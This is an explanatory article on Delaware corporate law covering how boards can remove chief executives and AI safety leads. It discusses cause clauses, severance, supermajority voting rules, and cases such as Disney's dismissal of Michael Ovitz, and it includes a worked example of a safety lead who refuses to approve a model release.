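# Removal protections for executives and safety leads at AI developers

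## What does it mean to protect an executive from removal?

A removal protection is any rule that makes it harder for a company to dismiss someone. It can limit the grounds for dismissal, require a larger vote, make the company pay a large sum, or let a court or arbitrator review the decision afterwards. Many chief executives of American companies have at least one such protection, most often the payment. At companies that develop advanced AI, the subject also includes the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to train or release, since the company can dismiss them too.

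### Who hires and who fires

Most Silicon Valley start-ups that raise outside money are corporations, often registered in Delaware, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in a commentary on OpenAI. Delaware's rules are therefore the usual starting point, though a company registered in another state follows that state's statute.

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's stockholders elect its directors at an annual meeting (section 211). Each share carries one vote unless the charter, the founding document that the company files with the state, provides otherwise (section 212). The candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority (section 216). The directors form the board, which manages the business or directs its management. The board appoints the officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who run the company from day to day.

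In a young company, usually only a few stockholders matter. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) describes how venture capital firms ask for board seats when they invest and together often end up with most of the votes. Control of the board then gives them influence over who is hired and fired as senior management.

One person is often both an officer and a director, as when a chief executive sits on the board. The board can remove that person as an officer, but the statute gives stockholders the power to remove directors. A chief executive who is fired can therefore still vote as a director, unless the company has tied the board seat to the office.

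Under Delaware law, even a majority stockholder has to go through the directors to remove a chief executive, unless the company's charter says otherwise. John Gorman could vote a majority of the stock of Westech Capital, a financial company in Texas. He used his votes to adopt a bylaw (bylaws are a company's internal rules) that let stockholders remove officers directly, then removed the chief executive, Gary Salamone, and took the job himself. In *Gorman v. Salamone*, Vice Chancellor Noble (2015) held the bylaw invalid because choosing who runs the company is a substantive business decision, and a bylaw cannot take such decisions away from the board. A charter can expressly reserve the removal of officers for stockholders, according to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*.

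### The Delaware defaults

Officers usually serve at will, meaning either side can end the relationship at any time, for any lawful reason or for none. Section 142 of the Delaware Code, which does not use that phrase, lets the bylaws or the board decide how the company chooses officers and how long they serve. Under that section, each officer stays until a successor takes over, unless the officer resigns or is removed first. As Noble pointed out, it contains no rule on who can remove an officer or why. Bylaws commonly supply one, and Westech's allowed the board to remove any officer "with or without cause, at any time".

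Under Section 141(b), a majority of all the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum can act for the board, unless the charter or bylaws require more. On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum, and three of those five can dismiss the chief executive. The bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as a third of the board unless the charter forbids it. On the same board, three directors would then make a quorum, and two of them could dismiss the chief executive. Section 141(f) requires every director to consent before the board can act without a meeting, so a chief executive with a board seat can block that route by declining to sign. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others, in which case the majority is counted by votes.

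Section 141(k) sets different rules for directors. The holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in director elections can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. The main exception is for staggered boards, which the statute calls "classified" and which have two or three groups of directors whose terms end in different years. Stockholders can remove these directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. The section does not define cause, and the term is unrelated to the grounds listed in an executive's contract.

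In practice, a staggered board protects a chief executive whom the directors support by delaying the directors' replacement. If nine directors serve in three groups of three, a majority stockholder without cause to remove directors can replace three at the first annual meeting and three more at the second. The old directors keep their majority until that second meeting.

There are two smaller exceptions. Some companies allow cumulative voting, which lets a stockholder put all of their votes on one candidate. At those companies, a minority large enough to elect a director can also prevent that director's removal without cause. The second exception applies where the charter lets one class of stock elect particular directors, because only that class votes on removing them without cause. This matters a good deal at a company where a founder or a trust holds a special class of shares.

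Delaware's courts have rejected bylaws that make directors harder to remove than section 141(k) allows. In 2009 the board of Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, adopted bylaws under which stockholders could remove a director only for cause and only by a two-thirds vote. The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, ruled in a 2015 case about VAALCO Energy that a bylaw cannot require cause where the board is not staggered. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017), Nutrisystem's board responded by dropping the cause requirement but kept the two-thirds vote. The court struck down the two-thirds requirement in January 2017, in *Frechter v. Zier*. According to K&L Gates' *Chancery Court Decision, Invalidating Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw, Has Broad Implications* (2017), the court found that it conflicted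 with the simple majority in the statute.

The law gives companies much more freedom with officers. A bylaw can raise the number of directors who must agree to a decision, and the company can set an officer's term however it likes. Most protections for executives are therefore in documents that the company itself writes.

### The power to remove and the price of removing

A board that is free to dismiss its chief executive may still have to pay severance. A typical executive contract lists the grounds that count as cause and promises severance (cash and early vesting of shares) if the company dismisses the executive without cause. The executive leaves office either way, and any later dispute over whether the board had cause is about money.

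A protection can also limit the board's power to remove an executive, so that the board cannot do so even if it pays severance. Lowry Baldwin co-founded an insurance business and took it public in 2019 as BRP Group. He wanted to sell most of his shares and keep control, so the company signed an agreement that required his side's written approval for a long list of actions, including hiring, dismissing or replacing the chief executive. By the time of the lawsuit, the chief executive was his son Trevor. The requirement would last for as long as Baldwin and his fellow holders owned at least 10% of the stock. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) explained in *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc* that the board had to keep Trevor as chief executive indefinitely unless his father agreed otherwise.

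A protection that makes removal expensive deters a poor company more than a rich one, and a determined enough board will pay. A veto works the same way regardless of the company's wealth. A board with the legal power to remove an executive can also fail to keep that executive out, for reasons outside the company's governing documents. Foley & Lardner observe that OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but that his support among employees and investors brought him back within days.

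### Four questions, and where the answers are

Any removal protection can be described by who decides, on what grounds, by what vote, and who, if anyone, can review the decision. If a chief executive has no special protection, the board can remove them on any lawful ground by a majority vote of the directors present. Only a court can review that decision, by hearing an ordinary claim of unlawful dismissal or breach of duty.

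Each protection changes at least one answer. BRP's agreement changed the first by adding the founder to the board. Nutrisystem's bylaw changed the second and third for its directors. A contract changes the fourth if it sends disputes to an arbitrator who decides afresh whether the board had cause (de novo review). Under a severance clause, the second question determines whether the executive is owed money, not whether they can be dismissed. The board may dismiss on any lawful ground, but it owes severance on some of them.

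The answers are scattered over several documents, and some of these are much easier to change than others.

| Document | What it usually settles | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment contract | Grounds for dismissal without severance; the severance itself; arbitration | The company and the executive, by agreement |
| Bylaws | Who removes officers; how many directors must agree | Stockholders, and also the board if the charter allows it |
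| Charter | Votes per share; special classes of stock; higher voting thresholds | The board and the stockholders together |
| Stockholder agreement | Vetoes for a founder or investor | The parties, on the agreement's own terms |
| Statute | The defaults, and the limits on everything above | The state legislature |

Bylaws are the weakest of these as a defence against the board. Under Section 109 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can always amend the bylaws, and most charters let directors amend them too. Where directors have that power, a board majority can repeal a protective bylaw and then dismiss the executive, unless the company has also raised the vote required to amend its bylaws. A bylaw also cannot contradict the charter or the statute.

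A charter is harder to move. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board must first adopt a resolution proposing the change, and then the holders of a majority of the outstanding stock must approve it, so neither side can usually act alone. If the charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, for stockholders or for directors, only that same larger vote can repeal the requirement. A two-thirds rule in the charter therefore protects itself, while the same rule in the bylaws has no such help from section 242. (A revised version of the section took effect on August 1, 2026, and it keeps both rules.)

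Stockholder agreements are the least settled case. BRP could neither end its agreement nor amend it without the founder's side. After a stockholder sued, the company softened the terms so that the founder would have to consent to anything all eight independent directors approved. Laster found that this change answered the objection that the veto over officers took management away from the board. But he found that the veto still conflicted with section 142, which leaves the choice of officers to the bylaws or the board, not to a side agreement. The legislature soon added section 122(18), which, according to Hogan Lovells' *Wagner v. BRP*, overrules the decision except for lawsuits that began before August 1, 2024. A founder's contractual veto over the dismissal of a chief executive was invalid in May 2024 but may now be lawful.

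### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted the form of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013, but its courts first ruled on their directors' duties on July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026). The case concerned a financing deal at MPower Financing. The court held that directors who approve a change of control at a PBC need not get the highest value for stockholders, according to *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware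 Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

The PBC rules don't cover the removal of officers, so the ordinary defaults apply, but the PBC form changes the reasons a board can weigh. If choosing a chief executive is part of managing the company, as Noble held, then a PBC's directors can presumably either dismiss or keep one who is good for the share price and bad for the public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, their balancing is sufficient if the decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgement would approve. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. The PBC form itself gives no claim to a researcher who loses a job after warning about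 a model.

### Chief executives and safety leads

A safety lead is the senior person responsible for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable, and an evaluation lead is the one responsible for testing it for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Neither is necessarily a board-appointed officer. Westech's bylaws let the chairman or president dismiss any officer he or she had appointed, with or without cause, unless the board provided otherwise. At a company with a similar rule, a safety lead appointed by the chief executive can lose the job without the directors discussing it. An employee below officer rank has even less claim to the board's attention.

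The same rule can have opposite effects for a chief executive and a safety lead because different people have the power to dismiss them. Suppose that a company requires six of its nine directors to approve a dismissal. Four directors can then block the chief executive's dismissal, and if the chief executive has a seat and may vote, three allies are enough. This weakens the board, the only body whose job is to judge the chief executive. For the safety lead, the same rule takes the decision away from the chief executive, whose plans the safety lead may have to oppose, and gives it to the board.

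Severance also protects chief executives and safety leads differently. A large payment may make a board hesitate to dismiss its chief executive. The same clause in a safety lead's contract helps that person financially, but a rich developer can easily pay it, and the company no longer has the person who raised the objection.

These effects depend on who is right in each dispute. The six-vote rule also protects a chief executive who holds back a release against investors' wishes and a safety lead who is bad at the job.

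## What counts as cause in an executive contract?

A company owes severance unless it dismisses an executive for cause, and only the grounds listed in the contract count as cause. A company that dismisses an executive for a good reason that is not on the list still owes severance.

Most American employees work at will, so they have no list of grounds for dismissal. *Anticipating Harassment* (Arnow-Richman, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) describes chief executives' contracts as listing a handful of narrowly drafted grounds, which are generally interpreted in the executive's favour under the law. Gavin McElroy, a lawyer who says he has negotiated about 4,000 executive contracts, told the legal news service Law360 that virtually everyone with such a contract bargains for a payout on any dismissal without cause. He added that executives resist wording that would make it easy for the company to avoid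 paying.

### The grounds, one by one

Public companies file many of their executives' contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. One common definition of cause begins with three grounds: a material act of misconduct at work, a crime, and any other misconduct likely to injure the company. Contracts often add material breach, refusal to follow directions, failure to perform and violation of company policy. Most of these grounds have qualifiers such as "wilful" or "material", which can exclude a good deal of bad conduct.

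A felony is a serious crime, usually one that carries more than a year in prison. In the common form, the company has cause if the executive committed acts that meet the legal definition of a felony, so it need not wait for a trial. Other contracts require a conviction or a guilty plea. Under those contracts, the company has no cause on this ground if the executive is never charged, and it may have to pay severance to someone who is convicted a year later. Lesser crimes often count only if they involve dishonesty or moral turpitude (roughly, depravity), which leaves out most traffic offences.

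Contracts list fraud and theft from the company either as a separate ground for cause or as examples of misconduct. Fraud requires deliberate deception, so a careless accounting error or an honest forecast that turns out wrong doesn't qualify. The common form also exempts small, customary personal use of company property.

For misconduct, "wilful" excludes accidents and carelessness. Many contracts also provide that an act is not wilful if the executive did it in good faith, reasonably believing that it served the company. "Material" excludes minor lapses. "Demonstrable harm" requires the company to prove an actual injury, such as a lost customer or a fine, so it excludes dangerous conduct that caused none.

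Suppose a chief executive tells staff to skip a test for dangerous capabilities, and the model turns out to be harmless. The act was deliberate and probably material, but the company can't show any harm. Under a clause that requires demonstrable harm, the company would owe severance if the board fired the executive. The common form of the clause covers misconduct that "would reasonably be expected" to cause material injury, so the board could argue that it had cause.

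Material breach means a serious violation of the contract, including the promises that usually come with it, such as keeping secrets and not working for a competitor. Giving a rival the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model itself) would almost certainly be a material breach, while filing an expenses report late would not.

Refusal to follow a direction normally counts as cause only if the direction is lawful and comes from the board or the person to whom the executive reports, and the refusal is wilful. An executive who tries to carry out an instruction and fails has not refused it. Some contracts also require the direction to be consistent with the executive's position, so a chief scientist's refusal to clean the offices would not be cause.

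Failure to perform usually means a wilful or continued failure to carry out one's duties, with an exception for illness, rather than poor performance. It covers an executive who stops coming to work, but not one who works long hours and makes bad decisions. Some contracts list gross negligence as a separate ground, which can cover bad decisions if they are careless enough. Missed targets, a failed product or the board's loss of confidence are therefore rarely cause, although they are common reasons for wanting a new chief executive.

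Policy violation is potentially the broadest ground, because the company writes the policies and can change them while the executive is in office. Executives often ask to limit it to "material" violations of "written" policies, or to policies the company had already given them. An AI developer could use this ground against a chief executive who releases a model without the tests its safety policy requires, or against a safety lead who breaches a confidentiality policy by discussing test results with an outside researcher.

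The clause commonly opens with the words "as determined in good faith by the Company". An executive who disputes the company's decision may then have to show bad faith, which is harder than showing a mistake, though much depends on who reviews the decision. Other contracts require a supermajority of the board to find cause.

### Notice and cure

Many contracts require the company, on some grounds, to give the executive written notice of the problem and a set period, often 30 days, to fix (or "cure") it. The company can dismiss the executive for cause on that ground, without severance, only if the problem continues after that period.

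A cure period suits conduct that an executive can reverse, such as neglecting a duty or holding a forbidden outside job. It makes little sense for theft, and many contracts limit it to breaches that can be cured. The executive gets a warning, and a board looking for a pretext has to name one early enough for the executive to fix the problem. But an executive can do the minimum, wait for the period to end and then go back to the old behaviour, unless the contract denies a second chance for the same breach.

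The executive also usually stays in office during the period. To limit the damage, the board can take away some of the executive's duties, but this may give the executive a claim of their own.

### Good reason

Good reason is the executive's counterpart to cause, a list of things the company must not do. If the company does one of them, the executive can resign and collect the same severance as on a dismissal without cause. The usual examples are a material cut in pay, a material reduction in authority or duties, a move to a distant office and a material breach of the contract by the company.

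Without a "good reason" clause, a company could avoid paying severance by halving a chief executive's salary or removing every department from their control, then waiting for them to resign.

To resign with severance, the executive typically has to object in writing within 90 days of the change, give the company 30 days to reverse it, and, if it doesn't, leave within a fixed time. American tax rules on deferred pay encourage this sequence. An executive who complains informally and keeps working for a year often loses the right to severance on resigning.

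If a contract says only that the executive will have "such duties as the chief executive assigns", it is hard to show that losing a particular duty is a reduction. A safety lead who loses the power to approve releases can show this much more easily if the contract mentions that power.

### What studies of the contracts found

In *An Empirical Analysis of CEO Employment Contracts*, Thomas and Schwab (2006) examined 375 chief executives' contracts at companies among the 1,500 largest US public corporations. They compared the wording with the standard terms for other workers and asked whether the contracts served only the executives or also protected the employers.

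Arnow-Richman and colleagues studied whether the #MeToo movement, which from late 2017 exposed sexual misconduct by powerful people at work, had changed the definitions of cause that boards asked for. They collected the 2015 to 2020 employment agreements of chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies, and coded by hand the grounds they listed as cause. Traditional definitions mostly did not cover such misconduct, so a company that dismissed a chief executive over it risked having to pay severance.

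In 2018 the Los Angeles Times was already reporting, from employment lawyers and pay experts, that some companies had begun to mention sexual harassment explicitly. Arnow-Richman and colleagues found a significant increase in grounds that covered harassment, discrimination and violations of company policy. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, gives these figures from the study:

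| Term in the chief executive's agreement | Change in share of companies, 2015–2020 |
| --- | --- |
| Harassment or discrimination is a specific ground | 4% to 12% |
| Violation of company policy is a ground | 57% to 69% |
| The executive has an opportunity to cure | 71% to 67% |
| A finding of cause needs a supermajority of the board | 27% to 18% |

Harassment became three times as common as a listed ground for dismissal but remained uncommon. Policy violations probably matter more in practice, because about two-thirds of the agreements made them grounds for dismissal and most large companies have a policy against harassment. Executives kept most of their procedural protection, since clauses giving them an opportunity to cure hardly became less common. The CHRO Association also notes that many of the new grounds have the same kind of qualifiers as the old ones, so misconduct may still count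 as cause only if it was intentional, serious or harmful.

These figures describe the chief executives of large listed companies, so they are weak evidence about a safety lead at a private AI developer. They do suggest that boards can get broader definitions of cause when they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Arnow-Richman and colleagues caution that the changes are on paper, and that boards might not act differently when a case arises.

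### How Disney came to pay Michael Ovitz

Disney is the best-known example of a company that lacked cause to dismiss an executive. In 1995 it hired Michael Ovitz, a founder of Hollywood's leading talent agency, as president on a five-year contract, then dismissed him after fourteen months. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re the Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* valued his severance at about $130 million, and the law firm Perkins Coie put it at $140 million.

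Ovitz owned 55% of the agency and earned $20 million to $25 million a year from it, and he would not give that up without what he called "downside protection". Disney could dismiss him without severance only for gross negligence or malfeasance (wrongdoing in office). If it dismissed him for any other reason, he would receive his remaining salary, $7.5 million for each remaining year in place of bonuses, immediate vesting of three million stock options and $10 million for a second set of options. If he left for a reason the contract did not permit, he would forfeit his remaining benefits, and Disney could ask a court to stop him from working for a competitor.

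By the autumn of 1996, Disney's directors were discussing Ovitz's dismissal. Michael Eisner, the chief executive, first encouraged him to take a job at Sony, which would have spared Disney the severance. Those talks failed, and Ovitz said he would chain himself to his desk. Eisner repeatedly asked Sanford Litvack, Disney's general counsel, whether the company had cause. Litvack reviewed the facts, consulted two colleagues in the legal department and concluded that it did not, calling the question "a no brainer".

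Litvack also refused to threaten Ovitz with dismissal for cause to make him accept less. He thought this unethical, and he expected Ovitz's lawyers to make Disney admit that it had no cause. Disney would then have faced a lawsuit for wrongful termination and gained a reputation for breaking its contracts. It paid Ovitz roughly $38 million in cash and let his three million options vest. On the court's valuation, the options made up about 70% of the total.

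Shareholders sued, claiming among other things that Ovitz had been insubordinate, lied habitually and broken the company's rules on expenses and gifts. *In re the Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2005) rejected all of these claims after a 37-day trial. Many of Ovitz's efforts had failed, but mostly because he and his colleagues had opposite ideas about how to run the business. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, which upheld the decision, this did not mean that he had intentionally disobeyed Eisner.

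A longer list of grounds might therefore not have helped Disney. Broad definitions of cause typically include insubordination, dishonesty and policy violations, but Chandler found no evidence of any of them. Disney would have needed a ground that covered unsatisfactory performance or a poor fit with colleagues, and someone with Ovitz's alternatives would have been very unlikely to agree to that.

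The directors did not have to repay the money. Chandler found that their conduct fell well short of best practice but breached no legal duty. So under Delaware law, a board that agrees to a generous contract in good faith and later honours it is unlikely to be liable for the cost.

### The cost of one dismissal

Smaller contracts work the same way. An imaginary executive has a salary of $500,000 and a target bonus of $250,000. She received 480,000 shares when she joined, which vest (become hers to keep) at 10,000 a month over four years. Each share is worth $20. Her contract entitles her to a year's salary, the target bonus and an extra twelve months of vesting if the company dismisses her without cause.

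The company dismisses her after eighteen months. By then 180,000 shares, worth $3.6 million, have vested, and 300,000 shares, worth $6 million, have not.

| | Dismissal for cause | Dismissal without cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $0 | $500,000 |
| Bonus | $0 | $250,000 |
| Early vesting of 120,000 shares | $0 | $2,400,000 |
| Total severance | $0 | $3,150,000 |
| Value of unvested shares lost | $6,000,000 | $3,600,000 |

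A dismissal without cause pays her $3.15 million more than a dismissal for cause, and about three-quarters of that is shares. If the share price triples to $60 before the dismissal, her severance rises to $7.95 million. If the contract also lets all of her shares vest at once, it rises to $18.75 million. At a fast-growing company, the clause on vesting usually matters more than the clause on salary. In both columns, she keeps the shares that have already vested, though some contracts let the company buy them back cheaply after a dismissal for cause.

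A doubtful claim of cause can also save the company money. Suppose both sides think she has a 70% chance of winning the full $3.15 million, and a dispute would cost each of them $300,000 in legal fees. On average, she would win about $2.2 million, which leaves her $1.9 million after her fees and costs the company $2.5 million including its own. Both do better by settling for an amount between $1.9 million and $2.5 million, so the company saves at least $650,000 compared with paying her in full by alleging cause that it probably doesn't have. Litvack declined to put this kind of pressure on Ovitz. Clear definitions of cause reduce the pressure because they leave less doubt about who would win.

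### A safety lead who refuses to approve a release

Suppose this executive is the safety lead at an AI developer. The company's safety policy requires her written approval for each model release. The chief executive orders her to approve one by Friday. She refuses because her team has not finished testing whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The chief executive then dismisses her.

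Conflicts over safeguards have already led to litigation. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which reached a California court in June, alleges that the plaintiff advocated for AI safeguards and that the company unlawfully retaliated against him. A claim of unlawful retaliation does not depend on how a contract defines cause, but the safety lead's severance does, and the three definitions below would treat her very differently.

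| Definition | Grounds | Is her refusal cause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | Felony conviction; gross negligence; malfeasance | No |
| Standard | Felony; wilful misconduct that causes demonstrable harm; material breach; wilful refusal to follow lawful directions, after notice and 30 days to cure | Arguable |
| Broad | Any crime or dishonesty; any policy violation; insubordination; unsatisfactory performance; conduct against the company's interests, all as the company determines | Probably |

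Under the narrow definition, which resembles Ovitz's, she collects her severance. She committed no crime, and waiting for test results is close to the opposite of gross negligence. The company would have to argue that her refusal was wrongdoing in office, which is implausible because its own policy gave her the decision.

Under the standard definition, the company would rely on her refusal to follow directions. The Disney decision is little help to her because Ovitz, unlike her, had not intentionally disobeyed anyone. Her best reply is that the policy calls for her judgement, so an order to reach a particular conclusion is inconsistent with her position. The company would answer that she reports to the chief executive, who is entitled to overrule her. If the contract treats good-faith acts as not wilful, she should win on that point. If a law requires the company to follow its published safety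 policy, she can also argue that the order was unlawful.

The cure period could also help her, because the company has to give her 30 days to approve the model and her team may finish the tests in that time. If the results are good, she can approve the release, and the company no longer has cause. If they are bad, she has a much stronger argument that she acted in the company's interest. The chief executive may release the model without her in the meantime, but the company would then find it awkward to claim that she was still refusing to approve it, because her approval would no longer be needed.

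The other standard grounds are weaker. If a delay reduced sales, the company could probably prove that harm, but it would also have to show that careful testing was misconduct. Alleging material breach adds little unless her contract separately requires her to obey the chief executive.

The broad definition gives the company several arguments. It can call the refusal insubordination, the delay unsatisfactory performance, and the lost sales harm to its interests. If she explained her concerns to a colleague who was not cleared to hear them, it can add a policy violation. Because the company determines whether cause exists, she may have to prove that it decided in bad faith. She could still succeed, for instance with messages showing that the chief executive wanted her out and then looked for a ground.

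An explicit exception would protect a safety lead better than a general word such as "wilful". It could read: "A good-faith decision to withhold approval under the safety policy is not cause on any ground." The exception needs the words "on any ground" because, if it applied only to the refusal ground, the company could cite unsatisfactory performance instead. The good-faith requirement would exclude a safety lead who withheld approval to get a pay rise or who had not bothered to run the tests.

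Even with the exception, the chief executive could leave her in office and give the power of approval to someone else. To cover that, her contract's definition of good reason would have to include losing that power or a change in who she reports to. She could then resign and receive the same $3.15 million.

Even with both terms, the company can dismiss her for refusing as long as it pays, and she still loses 180,000 unvested shares, worth $3.6 million. Only early vesting of all her shares would remove that loss, but it would also pay her $6.75 million if the company dismissed her for being bad at the job.

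## When must more than a majority of the board agree?

A contract can require a supermajority of the board (usually two-thirds or three-quarters) to find cause, but this requirement affects only what the company pays. A bylaw or charter can require a supermajority for any dismissal of the executive. A charter can also give the decision to the holders of one class of shares, in which case even a large majority of directors may not be enough.

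Suppose a chief executive would receive $3.15 million if the company dismissed her without cause. Five of the seven directors vote to dismiss her for fraud. If her contract requires three-quarters of the board to find cause, the vote is one short, so she is dismissed without cause and receives the $3.15 million. If the bylaws require three-quarters of the board to remove her, she stays in office. If the charter reserves the decision for a class of shares, she stays until the holders of that class vote her out, and she may own most of that class.

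### How the three devices work

A clause on finding cause typically requires a board meeting called for the purpose, reasonable notice to the executive and a chance for the executive to respond with a lawyer present. The directors then vote on a resolution stating what the executive did. In Law Insider's *Common use of Cause Clause in Contracts*, a contract from a company called Edgen requires the votes of "not less than two-thirds of the entire membership of the Board", and seems to exclude the executive from the count. An ordinary majority can still dismiss the executive, but the company owes severance if the vote on cause fails. It may also owe severance if the board skips the hearing, even if the evidence of cause is strong.

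The bylaws of the investment bank Morgan Stanley, filed with its *Form 8-K* (2005), required "a three-quarters vote of the entire Board of Directors" to remove whoever was chairman and chief executive on May 31, 1997, the year the bank merged with Dean Witter. They required the same vote to change his role, duties or authority. Without that second requirement, a simple majority could have left him his title and given his powers to someone else.

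A charter can reserve the removal of officers for stockholders, so it can also give that decision to one class of shares. OpenAI has a two-thirds rule, while SpaceX uses a class vote. If the class votes in addition to the board, its holders have a veto. If it votes instead of the board, the directors can't dismiss the chief executive even unanimously. In either case, a chief executive who owns most of the class can block their own removal. Ending the arrangement would require a charter amendment, and Delaware law generally gives a class its own vote on an amendment that would take away its special rights.

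### Counting the votes

On a board of seven directors, a majority is four votes, two-thirds is five (4.67 rounded up) and three-quarters is six (5.25 rounded up). The number of directors needed to block a removal is four under a majority rule, three under a two-thirds rule and two under a three-quarters rule. Rounding can make a rule stricter than it sounds, since six out of seven is 86%. A board of eight also needs six votes to reach three-quarters, but blocking a removal takes three directors instead of two.

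The number of votes required also depends on which directors the rule counts. Morgan Stanley's bylaws defined the "entire" board as the number of directors there would be with no vacancies. Under that definition, an empty seat, an abstention or a recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest) has the same effect as a vote against removal. Other rules count only the directors in office, only those at the meeting or only those who are not employees.

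| Board with seven seats | Directors who can vote | Majority | Two-thirds | Three-quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seats filled | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| One recusal; rule counts the entire board | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Two vacancies; rule counts the entire board | 5 | 4 | 5 | Impossible |
| Two vacancies; rule counts directors in office | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Two employees; rule counts only non-employee directors | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
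| Three absences; rule counts those present | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If two seats are vacant, a rule requiring three-quarters of the entire board makes removal impossible until the company fills one. If the rule counts only the directors present, a supermajority requirement adds no protection at a meeting with the minimum quorum, because all three thresholds require three votes. Under that rule, a chief executive's allies would do better to attend and vote no than to stay away.

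A majority can sometimes get around a supermajority rule by enlarging the board. Suppose four of seven directors want to remove the chief executive, and the company's documents let them create and fill new seats. If they add two directors who agree with them, they have six of nine votes, or two-thirds. To reach three-quarters, they would need to add five, giving them nine of twelve votes.

New seats can also help the chief executive. In April 2005 Morgan Stanley's board grew from eleven directors to thirteen when the bank's two co-presidents, who worked under chief executive Philip Purcell, joined it. The number of votes needed to remove Purcell rose from nine to ten, and the number needed to block his removal rose from three to four. If the co-presidents sided with Purcell, the three of them needed only one more director to keep him in office.

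### A model with seven independent directors

Suppose seven directors vote independently on whether to remove a chief executive. Each votes for removal with probability 0.6 if the executive ought to go and 0.2 if the executive ought to stay. These figures are invented to illustrate how the thresholds behave.

If each of seven directors favours removal with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of them do is C(7, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(7 − *k*), where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* directors from seven. When *p* is 0.6, the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven votes for removal are 29.0%, 26.1%, 13.1% and 2.8%. These add up to a chance of about 71% that a majority removes the executive.

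| Rule | Votes needed | Removal of an executive who ought to go | Removal of an executive who ought to stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 4 | 71% | 3.3% |
| Two-thirds | 5 | 42% | 0.5% |
| Three-quarters | 6 | 16% | 0.04% |

A higher threshold prevents some wrongful removals but also some justified ones. A two-thirds rule prevents about 29 removals in 1,000 votes on executives who ought to stay, and about 290 in 1,000 votes on executives who ought to go. If the two kinds of executive come up equally often, the two-thirds rule is better only if a wrongful removal does at least ten times as much harm as failing to make a justified one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it is better only if fewer than about one in eleven executives facing a vote ought to go.

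Raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters is much harder to justify, because the two-thirds rule already prevents most wrongful removals. With equal numbers of executives who should and should not be removed, a wrongful removal would have to be about sixty times as harmful as a failure to remove someone who should go.

At an AI developer, whether it is worse to remove a good leader or keep a bad one depends on whose job is at stake. A board might fear losing a good safety lead far more than keeping a mediocre one, because a successor might approve a dangerous release. But keeping a chief executive who ignores safety warnings could be a worse mistake than removing a good one.

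### Why directors' votes are not independent

Directors read the same reports and discuss the decision before they vote, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose that in one case in ten a misleading report leads the whole board to remove a good executive, and that in the other nine the directors vote independently as before. A majority rule then removes a good executive 13% of the time, and a two-thirds rule 10.4% of the time. When all votes were independent, the two-thirds rule made wrongful removals seven times rarer, but here it prevents only a fifth of them. A unanimous board that has heard only one side can still be wrong, so a hearing at which the executive can answer the report may do more good than a higher threshold.

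Some directors will also vote to keep the chief executive whatever the evidence. If the chief executive holds one of the seven seats and votes against removal, the chance of removing a bad chief executive falls to 54% under a majority rule, 23% under two-thirds and 5% under three-quarters. If one other director also always votes against removal, the chances are 34%, 8% and zero.

Directors can also divide by background, as they seem to have done at AOL Time Warner, formed when America Online merged with the media group Time Warner in January 2001. Its bylaws required a vote of three-quarters of the board to remove the chairman, Steve Case, who had run America Online. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Last Man Standing*, this meant at least 11 of the 14 directors, so Case needed only four to support him.

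In September 2002 several AOL Time Warner directors, including the vice chairman, Ted Turner, were campaigning against the chairman, Steve Case. People close to the situation expected Case to win any vote because several former AOL directors supported him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some on AOL Board Said to Oppose Case*. Those directors may have sincerely thought he was the right chairman, but if they shared a loyalty to him or to their old company, their votes were closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

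Case survived that campaign, then announced in January 2003 that he would step down in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Parsons Elected to Double Role at Top of AOL* described mounting pressure from shareholders, who had seen the company lose $200 billion in market value since the merger. The three-quarters rule probably kept him in the job a few months longer.

### What Delaware law allows

The Delaware Code lets a company raise the vote required for board decisions, with no exception for dismissing officers. Noble was more cautious in *Gorman v. Salamone*, the case about Westech's chief executive, writing in a footnote that a bylaw prescribing only how the board removes officers would "perhaps be permissible". A bylaw that made removal practically impossible, such as one requiring a unanimous vote that included the chief executive's own, would presumably be easier to challenge than a two-thirds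 rule.

John Gorman argued that his bylaw only set a procedure, which a bylaw may do, because the board could still remove officers. Noble replied that a court can look at a bylaw's purpose as well as its wording. This one let stockholders dismiss an officer for no reason and required the board to carry out the dismissal, even if the directors thought it would harm the company. He also saw a practical problem, because stockholders and the board could keep replacing each other's choice of chief executive indefinitely.

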